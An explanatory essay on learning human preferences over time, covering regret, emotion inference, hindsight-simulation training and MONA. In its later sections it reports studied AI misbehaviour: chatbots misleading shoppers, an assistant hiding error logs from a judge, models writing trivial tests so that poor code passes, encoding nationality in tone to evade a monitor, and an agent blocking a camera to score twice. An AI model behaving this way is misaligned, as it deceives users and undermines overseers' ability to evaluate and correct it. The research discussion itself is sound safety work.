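| Option | Past Ruth | Present Ruth | Future Ruth | Value with weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | Value with weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
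|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Leeds | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 6.6 |

Ruth should stay if she gives most weight to her present self, and go if she gives most weight to her future self. Pettigrew doesn't think there is one correct set of weights. A person might give less weight to a self she has little in common with, and some extra weight to a past self who made sacrifices. If Ruth spent her evenings for years studying for her bookkeeping exams, she may feel that she owes her past self something.

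The freedom to choose weights means that the method often won't settle a hard choice. The scores are also difficult to compare. A 9 from the ambitious Ruth in Bristol may not mean the same as a 9 from the Ruth who stayed, and Pettigrew has to argue that people can put their different selves' scores on a common scale. Giving the future self most of the weight is also risky, because any change that makes a person easier to please then looks like an improvement. An assistant trained to raise later ratings could do so by changing its users' values.

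Ruth can at least choose how much weight to give her self at different times. A developer who trains only on verdicts at six months gives all the weight to her self at that point, usually without asking her.

### When to ask, and what to do with the answers

How long to wait before asking people about a decision depends on the decision. A week is long enough to judge a kettle, but a new job may take a year. A developer should wait equally long before asking people who chose different options, because regret for acting and for not acting may change differently over time.

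Asking more than once shows how steady a verdict is. Börsch-Supan and colleagues repeated their survey about eighteen months later. The share with saving regret barely changed, from 61 to 62.5 per cent, but nearly a quarter of those who took part both times gave a different answer. A single survey may be enough to estimate how a group feels, but not to learn what Ruth thinks. Frequent short ratings would also reduce the influence of the worst week and the latest one. But each question takes up her time, and the fruit-picking experiment suggests that asking about regret too early can lead people to make worse choices.

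When Ruth's answers conflict, the developer should ask why she changed her mind. If she has learned that the commute takes an hour and ten minutes, the later answer is better. If she has forgotten why she was worried about leaving her sister, a note she wrote at the time may be more reliable. If she has come to care more about her career, neither answer is a mistake, and the developer should keep both and state how much weight each gets. After ten years she may have a husband and two children in Bristol and be very glad she moved, but that would be poor evidence that another bookkeeper from Leeds should do the same.

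## Inferring values from expressed regret and emotion

A developer could try to avoid choosing between Ruth's conflicting verdicts by ignoring them and watching what she does. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that no amount of observed behaviour can show what she wants unless the developer also assumes something about how well she pursues it.

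### Wanting and planning

One model represents a person as a reward function R paired with a planner p. The reward function assigns a number to each action she could take in each situation, and the planner turns those numbers into actions. The planner includes her reasoning, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both parts from it.

Every planner p has an opposite, −p, which does what p would do if every reward changed sign:

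(−p)(R) = p(−R)

If the rewards change sign too, the two changes cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

The table shows three versions of Ruth who all move to Bristol.

| Ruth's planner | Value of Bristol | Value of Leeds | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | 7 | 5 | Moves to Bristol |
| Picks the worst option | −7 | −5 | Moves to Bristol |
| Moves to Bristol regardless | 0 | 0 | Moves to Bristol |

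The second Ruth dislikes Bristol even more than Leeds and always picks the option she likes least. Her behaviour is consistent with this, though nobody would believe it about a real person. The third Ruth's planner ignores the rewards, so they could be any numbers, which makes the problem completely general. More data wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation.

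An assistant that made no assumptions about her planner could therefore do great harm. Whatever it did, some reward function would fit her behaviour and make the assistant's algorithmic regret at least half the maximum.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the rewards. Adding two minus signs to a program for the first Ruth gives a program for the second, so simplicity barely distinguishes them. An absurd account, such as one that gives a reward of 1 to whatever Ruth does and 0 to everything else, may even be simpler than a realistic one, which would have to describe all her biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect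 seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about minus signs for any reasonable programming language. They conjecture that the realistic account is more complicated, and support this with examples like the experiment above.

They also give a less artificial example from poker. Alice holds a full house, but Bob is betting as if his hand is even stronger. She calls instead of folding. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a big pot, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. The rewards for calling are opposite under these two motives, but she calls either way. An observer could learn more from what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

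Reward models have the same ambiguity. The Bradley–Terry formula can include a number β for how reliably people choose the better answer:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula gives 0.73 both with β = 1 and scores of 2 and 1, and with β = −1 and scores of −2 and −1. Developers avoid the second reading by fixing β at 1. This relies on a sensible assumption that doesn't come from the comparisons, namely that labellers tend to choose what they think is better.

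Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions, and point out that people must share many of them. For example, nearly everyone who hears about the effect of social security numbers calls it a bias, rather than concluding that people like paying prices that resemble their number.

### Regret as evidence of what someone wanted

People often express regret when something turns out differently from what they wanted. In a blog post, *Normative assumptions*, Stuart Armstrong proposed treating these expressions as true information about people's rewards. Observations can't prove or refute this normative assumption. It becomes part of the definition of what a person wants, so it should be judged by whether that definition is good.

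In his example, someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and then says either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". Suppose this person would say they were happy with the sword and unhappy with the phone. Their reward has four parts:

- α is the extra value of getting the sword instead of the phone.
- β is the extra value of saying "happy" instead of "unhappy", whatever the gift.
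- γ is an addition to β that applies only after getting the sword.
- δ is an addition to β that applies only after getting the phone.

A rational person would speak this way if β + γ is at least zero and β + δ is at most zero. An anti-rational person, who always does the worst thing by their own standards, would speak this way if both inequalities were reversed. Neither condition includes α, because the person didn't choose the gift. If we treat the words as just more behaviour, we can't infer from them which gift the person wanted.

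Assuming the stated regret is true adds the condition that α is at least zero, meaning the person wanted the sword at least as much as the phone. Four types of people would say the same words, and this assumption rules out two of them.

| What the person wants | What they want to say | Planner | Does the assumption allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | The truth | Rational | Yes |
| Phone | A lie | Rational | No |
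| Sword | A lie | Anti-rational | Yes |
| Phone | The truth | Anti-rational | No |

The third person wants the sword, tries to hide that preference, and fails completely. Armstrong notes that the assumption doesn't exclude this person, although it does determine which gift they wanted.

Observing more behaviour can now help. Suppose the person could also act to make the sword more likely. Someone who said they wanted it would then look rational if they had tried to get it and anti-rational if they had avoided it. A planner could still be good at getting gifts and bad at talking about them, but it would be more complicated. Simplicity therefore starts to favour the ordinary explanation, especially after several rounds with different gifts.

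Armstrong says the assumption is "kinda" correct. It depends on whether the person is speaking in private or to a beloved but formal relative who has just given them the present, and on whether they are really talking about that gift. The assumption needs exceptions for politeness and much else, and each one makes it more complicated. That weakens the argument from simplicity, because a complicated rule about when to believe regret is hard to tell apart from a complicated set of biases.

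He suggests asking people whether the regret they or others expressed was likely to be genuine, or looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. The first suggestion is practical, but a nephew who was polite about the sword may also be polite when asked whether he meant what he said. A developer would do better to ask people who have no stake in the answer, or to check whether the nephew ever takes the sword out of its box.

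Armstrong's other objection is that an assistant with no other source of values would simply minimise regret. One reader of the post imagined a "hyperregret disorder" that makes people regret every choice, so their regret wouldn't show what they prefer. Armstrong later told another reader that newer posts had mostly superseded this one.

The assumption would be more useful if it distinguished regret about a decision from regret about its result. Ruth is describing her rewards if she says "I wish the firm hadn't lost that client", but she is describing her planner if she says "I knew it was wrong when I signed, and I signed anyway". A developer should trust the choice less in the second case. A reward model that gave both remarks the same low score would lose this distinction.

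### From an emotion back to a desire

Armstrong's assumption takes a statement of regret more or less at face value. Psychologists who study how people read one another's emotions have built models that also allow for what the person expected. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, review this work. They start from the idea that people's emotions depend on how an outcome compares with their beliefs and desires. An observer who knows the outcome and sees the emotion can then reason backwards:

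P(b, d | e, o) ∝ P(e | b, d, o) × P(b, d)

Here b is what the person believed, d is what they wanted, e is their emotion and o is the outcome. The last term is how plausible each combination of belief and desire was beforehand. The term before it is how likely the emotion would be if the person had that belief and desire. The symbol ∝ means the observer multiplies the two terms for every combination and then rescales the products to add up to 1.

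The next three papers report experiments on different parts of this reasoning. *Affective cognition* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2015) tested whether people can reason from an emotion to its cause. First, 100 people watched stick figures win money on wheels with three prizes and rated how each figure felt, using eight emotions such as happiness and disappointment. The ratings depended on the amount won and how far it was above or below the wheel's average payoff. Falling below the average affected the ratings more than exceeding it by the same amount. So observers expect other people to react much as the gamblers in earlier studies did.

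A second group of 122 people saw the figure's emotions but not the result, and judged how likely each prize was. Ong and colleagues predicted these judgements by applying Bayes' rule to the first group's ratings and the size of each section of the wheel. The predictions correlated 0.81 with people's answers. This was close to the practical limit, since the answers from two halves of the group correlated about 0.90 with each other. The experiment tested how people infer outcomes, not desires, because everyone in the game presumably wanted more money.

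In a third experiment, people saw the result, the figure's face or both. When they saw both, a formula that combined the two sources predicted their judgements of the figure's emotions better (a correlation of 0.81) than the face alone (0.73) or the result alone (0.69). The formula may not describe every observer. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable*, a 2024 study, revisited the formula and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

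Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) studied desires directly in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*. In their story, Grace hears that a plane has crashed on a route that her colleague John often flies. She wants John either to live or to die, and believes he was either on that plane or on a safe flight. Participants learned what had happened to John, saw a photograph of Grace's face as she found out, and rated the four combinations of belief and desire.

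Separate groups supplied the numbers for the formula. One group rated how plausible each combination was before Grace reacted, and another rated how well each face fitted each combination. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the judgements of the 52 people in the test group.

Those people correctly inferred what Grace wanted in all eight versions of the story, but they identified both her belief and her desire in only two. They made little use of signs of surprise. Another group, who also saw her face before she learned John's fate, gave the correct combination of belief and desire the highest rating in every version. If Grace looked relieved at first and horrified later, for example, her expectation must have been wrong. In further experiments Grace caused the outcome herself, and people again struggled to infer her beliefs when her action made little sense given what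 she wanted and believed.

*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) studied richer motives using a British game show. Two players each secretly choose to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, they get nothing. The paper's model infers from a player's choice how much the player cares about money, about getting more or less than the other person, and about what the audience will think. It then predicts 20 emotions, including guilt, envy and relief.

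The researchers used predictions from 554 observers to fit the model's definition of each emotion word. They then tested the model against predictions from 1,512 observers, who saw a photograph and a short description of each of 20 players, such as a doctor volunteering abroad, and predicted how that player would feel. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the full model scored 0.85. A version that couldn't infer anything from the player's choice scored 0.76, and one that assumed players cared only about money scored 0.66. Observers expected similar joy from a player who shared the pot and one who stole all of it, although the player who stole won twice as much.

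This model predicts emotions from choices, so the experiment doesn't test the reverse inference, which a developer would need. But it suggests that emotions could reveal values that winnings don't. For example, a thief who looks guilty after winning probably cares about fairness.

The high scores in all three papers measure how well a model predicts what observers think, not whether the observers are right. Grace is fictional, and the researchers made her expressions by blending photographs. Houlihan and colleagues say they didn't test accuracy. A system that matched these observers would read Ruth's face about as well as a stranger does. It would also depend on a normative assumption, because its designers have to build into the formula that people usually look pleased when they get what they want.

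### One disappointed face, two different values

A worked example shows how much the inference depends on expectations. Suppose Ruth opens her contract, finds that the job pays £40,000 for a 40-hour week, and looks disappointed. A developer wants to know whether she cares more about pay or free time, and is initially 60 per cent confident that it is pay. Assume that people look disappointed 80 per cent of the time when a surprise is bad by their own standards, and 20 per cent of the time when it is good.

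If she had expected £50,000 for a 50-hour week, the contract offers less money and more free time. That is bad news if she cares more about pay and good news if she cares more about time. The developer multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing a disappointed face:

- pay: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
- free time: 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08

The probability that she cares more about pay rises to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or 86 per cent.

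If she had expected £30,000 for a 30-hour week, the same contract offers more money and less free time, so the chances swap:

- pay: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
- free time: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

The probability that she cares more about pay now falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32), or 27 per cent. The same contract and facial expression therefore support opposite conclusions in the two cases.

If the developer thinks each expectation is equally likely, she has a 50 per cent chance of looking disappointed whether she values pay or time more. The probability stays at 60 per cent, so the developer learns nothing from her reaction about which she values more. Someone who regrets everything causes the same problem, because their regret is equally likely whatever they value.

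A reward model trained only on contracts and facial expressions would learn that the contract was bad, but not whether to suggest a job with higher pay or one with shorter hours. As before, the developer can fix this by recording Ruth's expectations in advance. Without that record, the developer might still learn something from an earlier reaction, as Grace's observers did, or from what Ruth does next. For example, if Ruth asks for overtime, she probably wanted the money.

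### Agents trained on live reactions

Computer scientists began training agents on people's reactions well before RLHF became famous through language models. In 2009, Bradley Knox, who later developed the regret formula for comparisons, and Peter Stone introduced TAMER. A person watches an agent act and presses one key to approve or another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict this feedback for each possible action and takes the action with the highest prediction. It ignores the feedback it expects later, because Knox and Stone assumed the trainer had already considered the consequences. People taught TAMER to play passable Tetris within a few games, although programs that learned from the game's own score eventually played far better.

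TAMER treats approval as a stable property of an action in a given situation. James MacGlashan and colleagues challenged this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They had people train a virtual dog, and found that people gave more positive feedback on the same behaviour if the dog had been improving and more negative feedback if it had been getting worse.

Suppose the dog usually takes ten steps to reach its goal, and today takes eight. The trainer compares the two and gives feedback of +2. Once the dog takes eight steps every time, the same route gets 0. If the dog later learns to do it in six and then slips back to eight, the trainer gives −2. A fixed reward function can't give one route all three scores. If a developer fits one anyway, the route's score will depend on when the trainer gave most of the feedback.

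The regret in Knox's later formula wouldn't depend on how the dog had behaved before. If the best possible route takes six steps, an eight-step route would always score −2.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed a method called COACH for feedback that changes in this way. Praise makes the agent's latest action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves its likelihood unchanged. The method doesn't build a lasting table of rewards. It works because feedback relative to the agent's current performance shows which direction would be an improvement. An agent that tried to maximise praise might get more of it by getting worse and then recovering, since trainers in such experiments tend to praise more readily than they criticise.

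The same problem could affect a reward model trained on users' reactions to a chatbot. People who once thanked a chatbot for adding a column of figures correctly would hardly mention it now. A developer who pooled old and new reactions would partly be measuring how people's standards had risen. To correct for this, the developer could record which version of the assistant each person used and compare reactions only within that version, or keep collecting reactions as the assistant changes, as COACH does.

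TAMER and COACH need people to give feedback deliberately. EMPATHIC, which Yuchen Cui and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses reactions that people show anyway. Participants watched an agent drive a taxi in a simple game while a camera recorded their faces. The researchers trained a neural network to predict from facial expressions and head movements how good or bad recent events had been. The network could then rank events by how much people seemed to like them, and help to improve the agent while someone watched. It also transferred to some extent to a robot sorting objects. The researchers could learn what the reactions meant because participants had a financial stake in the agent's score, so it was known in advance what they wanted. No one has that information about Ruth when she is deciding where to live.

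Words can show more precisely what someone is reacting to. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2021), Theodore Sumers and colleagues trained agents on people's free-form comments about their actions. Their method estimates how positive a comment is and applies that score to whatever the comment mentions, so criticism of one choice doesn't have to count against the agent's other actions. Language models have since become good at reasoning about emotions. In 2024, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 1,280 short scenarios about people's goals, expectations and emotions. The models generally agreed with people's judgements about as well as people agreed with one another, and sometimes better.

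Other researchers have used brain signals instead of faces or words. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), Suzie Kim and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm using electrical signals that appear in people's brains when they notice an error. The arm performed about as well as one trained on a detailed, hand-written reward function. Its task was to pick up an object without hitting anything, and everyone agrees what counts as an error there. A brain signal might show that Ruth's contract surprised her, but the developer would still have to find out whether she had been hoping for more money or more free time.

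## Training on judgements made after the outcome is known

A developer who assigns people a goal doesn't have to guess what they were hoping for. Liang and colleagues did this in their simulated shop by giving each customer one fixed requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They could then check whether a chatbot got customers what they needed, and whether training it on hindsight ratings worked better than on immediate ones.

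### Hindsight simulation

The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has five steps:

1. A customer asks which of three televisions meets the requirement for the lowest price. The chatbot, which can see the full specifications, replies.
2. The customer buys one of the televisions or leaves with nothing.
3. A simulator works out what happens next, which in the shop means whether the television has 8K resolution.
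4. A judge considers the conversations and outcomes at two rival shops and picks the shop with the better service.
5. The developers train the chatbot on many such choices, either through a reward model or directly.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer, the simulator and the judge. Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step, so the judge chooses without knowing whether the television was any good. The two methods differ only in what the judge knows. Both produce pairwise comparisons, which the same Bradley–Terry formula can turn into scores.

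The simulator can give customers information about only the item they bought (partial hindsight) or about all three items (oracle hindsight).

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Immediate and hindsight ratings correspond to two ways of valuing advice:

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(s)

The sums run over every possible state of the world, s. U(s) is how well things would go for the customer in s, given what they do after the conversation. The customer's probability for s after the conversation is b(s), and the simulator's is w(s).

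Suppose a television is worth 1 to a customer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't, and the customer thinks the chances are even. The foresight value of buying it is 0.5 − 0.5, or 0. If the chatbot claims that the television has 8K and the customer becomes 95 per cent sure of it, the foresight value rises to 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9. The simulator calculates the hindsight value from the specifications and doesn't use the conversation, so if the television lacks 8K, its hindsight value is −1 whatever the chatbot claims.

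The chatbot can still raise the hindsight value by persuading the customer to buy a television that does have 8K, which is what the developer wants.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator needn't be very accurate. Its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot writes, so they give the chatbot no incentive to mislead anyone. Training can still teach the chatbot to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulator always gives Ruth a twenty-minute commute in Bristol, advice to move there will score too well even when the chatbot is honest.

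People's behaviour is also harder to simulate than a television's. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses predicted user engagement as a reward. It attributes 48 per cent of its simulator's errors to choices that were inherently random or depended on circumstances missing from the data.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, simulate much further ahead. A language model predicts what might happen over days, months and years if people followed a piece of advice. It then picks out affected groups, such as small business owners, and writes feedback from their point of view, which the developers use to improve the advice. This raised performance by more than 20 per cent on 100 prompts about indirect harm. But developers can't look up how small business owners will react to an untried policy, as they can look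 up whether a television has 8K resolution.

### How long the judge has to wait

Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about judges who see only the first N steps after a conversation. Suppose the judge compares outcomes A and B using the Bradley–Terry formula, with β for how reliably they pick the better one. The probability that they prefer A then lies between these two values:

logistic(β × (R(A) − R(B) − e)) and logistic(β × (R(A) − R(B) + e))

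Here R is the total reward over the whole future, and e is the most that the unseen part could matter:

e = γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

The discount factor γ is below 1, so e shrinks towards zero as N grows. With a long enough wait, the judge's choices become almost the same as those of someone who could see everything.

One step is enough to find out whether a television has 8K, but for Ruth the wait could be very long. If each month of her life is worth between −1 and 1, and γ is 0.9 per month, then after six months e is 0.9⁷ × 2 / 0.1, or about 9.6. That is nearly half of 20, the largest possible difference between two lives. After two years, e falls to about 1.4.

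The theorem assumes that judges accurately assess the outcomes they see. This assumption fails if a judge rates six months in Bristol by the worst week or by how far the months fell short of expectations, or if the judge has hindsight bias. Waiting longer reduces e but doesn't correct these errors.

### Results in the simulated shop

Liang and colleagues scored a chatbot with a measure they call true utility. The chatbot gets 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the customer buys something that fails their requirement. Otherwise, its score is the lowest price that would have met the requirement, divided by the price the customer paid. For example, if a customer who needs an 8K television pays $1,860 when the cheapest one costs $1,438, the chatbot gets 0.77.

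The table shows results for a chatbot built on Llama-2-7B. The researchers trained one version with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method for training against a reward model, and another with DPO, which doesn't use one. They rescaled satisfaction ratings to run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | +0.18 |
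| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | +0.18 |

The lowest possible score is −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of customers bought something that failed their requirement. Customers were still almost as satisfied as the scale allowed. Hindsight training was a large improvement, but its score of +0.18 is modest, since customers who ignored the chatbot and left would have scored 0. PPO still reached +0.12 with the chatbot's own small model as the simulator, which supports the paper's claim that a rough simulator can be good enough.

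They found the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Some of the effect carried over to questions unrelated to shopping. In one set of tests for made-up information, a chatbot built on Llama-3-8B averaged 44 per cent accuracy before training, 50 per cent after hindsight training and 43 per cent after training on immediate ratings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) used the shop data along with other tests, and found that RLHF made language models considerably more indifferent to the truth. The habits it measured included paltering, which means misleading people with technically true statements.

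### Two hundred real customers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with two chatbots built on Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate ratings and the other with partial hindsight. Each person saw a list of products, received a requirement, asked a chatbot about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

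| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome. Once buyers found out what they had bought, one chatbot's rating fell by more than a point and the other's barely changed. A developer who collected only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

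This is good evidence that training on simulated outcomes can help real people, at least when the outcome is a plain fact about a product. However, a language model supplied all the judgements used in training, and the people in the study only tested the finished chatbots. To check that the model judged as people would, the researchers had 30 people compare the shops in each of ten scenarios, and the model matched the majority every time. Ten scenarios is a small test, though, because a model that agreed with the majority only 75 per cent of the time would still match it on all ten about once in eighteen tries.

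A simulated customer may also change its mind more easily than a real one. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) had language models play students with a particular misconception. Once they received feedback, the models abandoned the misconception and solved the problem again, almost regardless of whether the feedback addressed the actual mistake. A simulated Ruth might likewise give up a false belief about Bristol at the first sign of trouble, while the real Ruth would need several months.

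The participants were told an outcome but never lived with it, and the study took about five minutes. The researchers also chose each participant's requirement, so participants couldn't discover that they had wanted the wrong thing. A real customer might insist on 8K, get it, and realise that she never notices the resolution and misses the wall space. Ruth might ask for the best-paid job, get it, and find that she cares more about seeing her sister. The shop experiments show that hindsight can correct false beliefs about products, but they don't test what happens when people's values change.

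### Judges who see only part of what happened

Liang and colleagues report one conversation in which a chatbot trained with hindsight was still dishonest. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and found that the racks were adjustable. With partial hindsight, customers never learn about the products they didn't buy, so this customer couldn't tell from the outcome that they had overpaid by $180.

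*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of problem in general. In one example, an assistant installs software and the judge sees only a log. If the installation fails, the assistant can hide the error message, which leaves the log blank. The judge then can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a failure that the user knows about is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −6, and half of all attempts succeed. An assistant that never hides errors is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5, or 2.5, on average, while one that always hides them is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6, or 2. But if the judge thinks a blank log has a 10 per cent chance of meaning a hidden failure and a 90 per cent chance of meaning the assistant didn't try, which is worth 0, the judge will value a blank log at −0.6. Hiding errors then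 appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 4.7, so training will favour it. Training stops favouring it only when the judge is more than 83 per cent sure that a blank log means a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite problem is overjustification, where an assistant puts too much effort into proving that it did well. They compare it to a doctoral student who uses a whole weekly meeting to go through last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. An assistant might fill the log with details the user would rather not read, because a suspicious judge would mark down a short log.

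They prove that if the behaviour that looks best to the judge isn't really the best, it must involve at least one of these problems. The proof starts from a simple identity:

apparent value = real value + overestimate − underestimate

If one behaviour has a lower real value than another but a higher apparent value, the judge must overestimate it more than the other or underestimate it less. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the judge sees.

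A developer who knows what the judge can see and what the judge infers from it can allow for both. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had failed. It produced the best behaviour in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. Even unlimited comparisons leave some of the user's preferences unknown. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so comparisons can't show how much the user minds that setting. It is also hard to know what judges believe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) explores requiring only that the developer's model of those beliefs be broad enough to include the true ones.

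*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a more pessimistic result. If a judge makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs well across a wide range of situations will give the answers the judge would believe rather than the answers its evidence supports. This is a concern for hindsight ratings too, because many of the errors in people's reactions are predictable. For example, an assistant could learn that people blame advice for outcomes caused by bad luck.

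*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to give the judge a fuller view. A monitor model reads the whole record of what an agent did and points out any deception. Another model checks the monitor's claims, and the agent loses reward for each claim it confirms. The monitor keeps training alongside the agent, so it can learn to spot new kinds of deception. The paper proves that the agent will behave honestly if the checker's errors are small and the penalty outweighs what the agent could gain by deceiving. In tests with small language models, the method reduced deception in role-play by 26 per cent more than the best alternative, and it raised the rate of honest success in an online shopping task by 39.8 per cent.

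A monitor like this could have caught the chatbot that hid the cheaper dishwasher, because the evidence was in the specifications. But it couldn't predict whether Ruth will make friends in Bristol, since no conversation contains that information.

### The case for judging by foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, recommend keeping outcomes out of the judgement altogether. They are worried about multi-step reward hacking, in which a system reaches a high score through several actions that work only in combination. An early action might, for example, make a later evaluation less reliable. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it gives each action credit for all the reward that follows:

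credit for an action = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the second term:

credit for an action = reward now + approval

Approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be, made without seeing what the action leads to. A system trained on approval can learn long plans only if their steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

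In the first of their three experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, so that a poor program could pass. Its measured score rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of tests. Training with MONA led to a lower measured score but better programs.

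In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites. It wrote a favourable summary for a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, but for an otherwise identical English teacher it wrote that the margin "needs careful consideration". With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.

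The loan experiment is weaker evidence that models learn to evade monitoring. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and the model still encoded the information in its tone. They suspect the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality from the start.

The third experiment used a small grid where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. Ordinary training led to this trick 91.5 per cent of the time and MONA never did, according to data checked in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026).

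Farquhar and colleagues then tested what happens when approval depends on outcomes. In the loan task, they scored each rewritten application by the decision a fixed copy of the model made on it. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites. This counts against using simulated outcomes as approval, although the "correct" decisions in that experiment were based on nationality. A measure of outcomes that rewarded fair decisions wouldn't have encouraged this.

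An overseer who relies on foresight can also reject good actions. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, so a system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

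The overseer also needs a source for its forecasts. In the original grid experiment, approval came from a perfect guide to the intended behaviour. Heath replaced this with approval learned by a simple model from examples. The best version never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, and his training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the original ones.

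### When rewarding outcomes invites gaming

Rewarding outcomes is risky when a system can make them look better than they are. Suppose an assistant suggests in month one that Ruth keep a diary of her good days in Bristol, then shows her the diary in month six before asking for her verdict. Her life there is worth 5 either way, but the diary raises her verdict from 5 to 7. Training that credits the suggestion with her later verdict would give it 2 extra points of reward. Under MONA, the overseer might approve of the diary as a pleasant hobby, but the suggestion would get no extra credit for raising the verdict.

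The table compares the two approaches on this example and two from the shop.

| Tactic | Judge forecasts the outcome | Judge sees the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claiming a television has 8K | Rewarded if the judge believes it | Penalised once the buyer finds out |
| Getting Ruth to record only good days | No reward for the higher verdict | Rewarded for the higher verdict |
| Hiding a cheaper dishwasher | Rewarded if the judge doesn't know of it | Rewarded if the buyer never learns of it |

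Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't prevent the false claim, because it takes only a single step. Discussing the hindsight method, they argue that for future systems more capable than people, it will be safer to keep judging by foresight and deal with flattery and false claims in other ways, such as giving judges better tools for checking answers. Liang and colleagues would reply that a persuasive assistant learns to manipulate the judge's forecast.

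The two methods conflict as advice for developers, because MONA forbids judging an assistant's actions by their results, and hindsight training depends on simulating those results. Their experiments don't contradict each other, though. Liang and colleagues studied single conversations in which the outcome was a fact about a product that the chatbot couldn't change, while Farquhar and colleagues studied tasks in which an early action could corrupt a later measurement.

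The choice between hindsight and foresight therefore depends on whether the assistant can more easily influence the measured outcome or the forecast. Hindsight is better for a shopping chatbot, since buyers can check what they bought and the chatbot has no further contact with them. Foresight is safer for an agent that runs someone's finances for a year and also writes the reports they use to judge it. Ruth's assistant is somewhere in between, because she will know more about Bristol in six months than any judge could now, but by then the assistant may have had a hundred more conversations with her that could influence her judgement.

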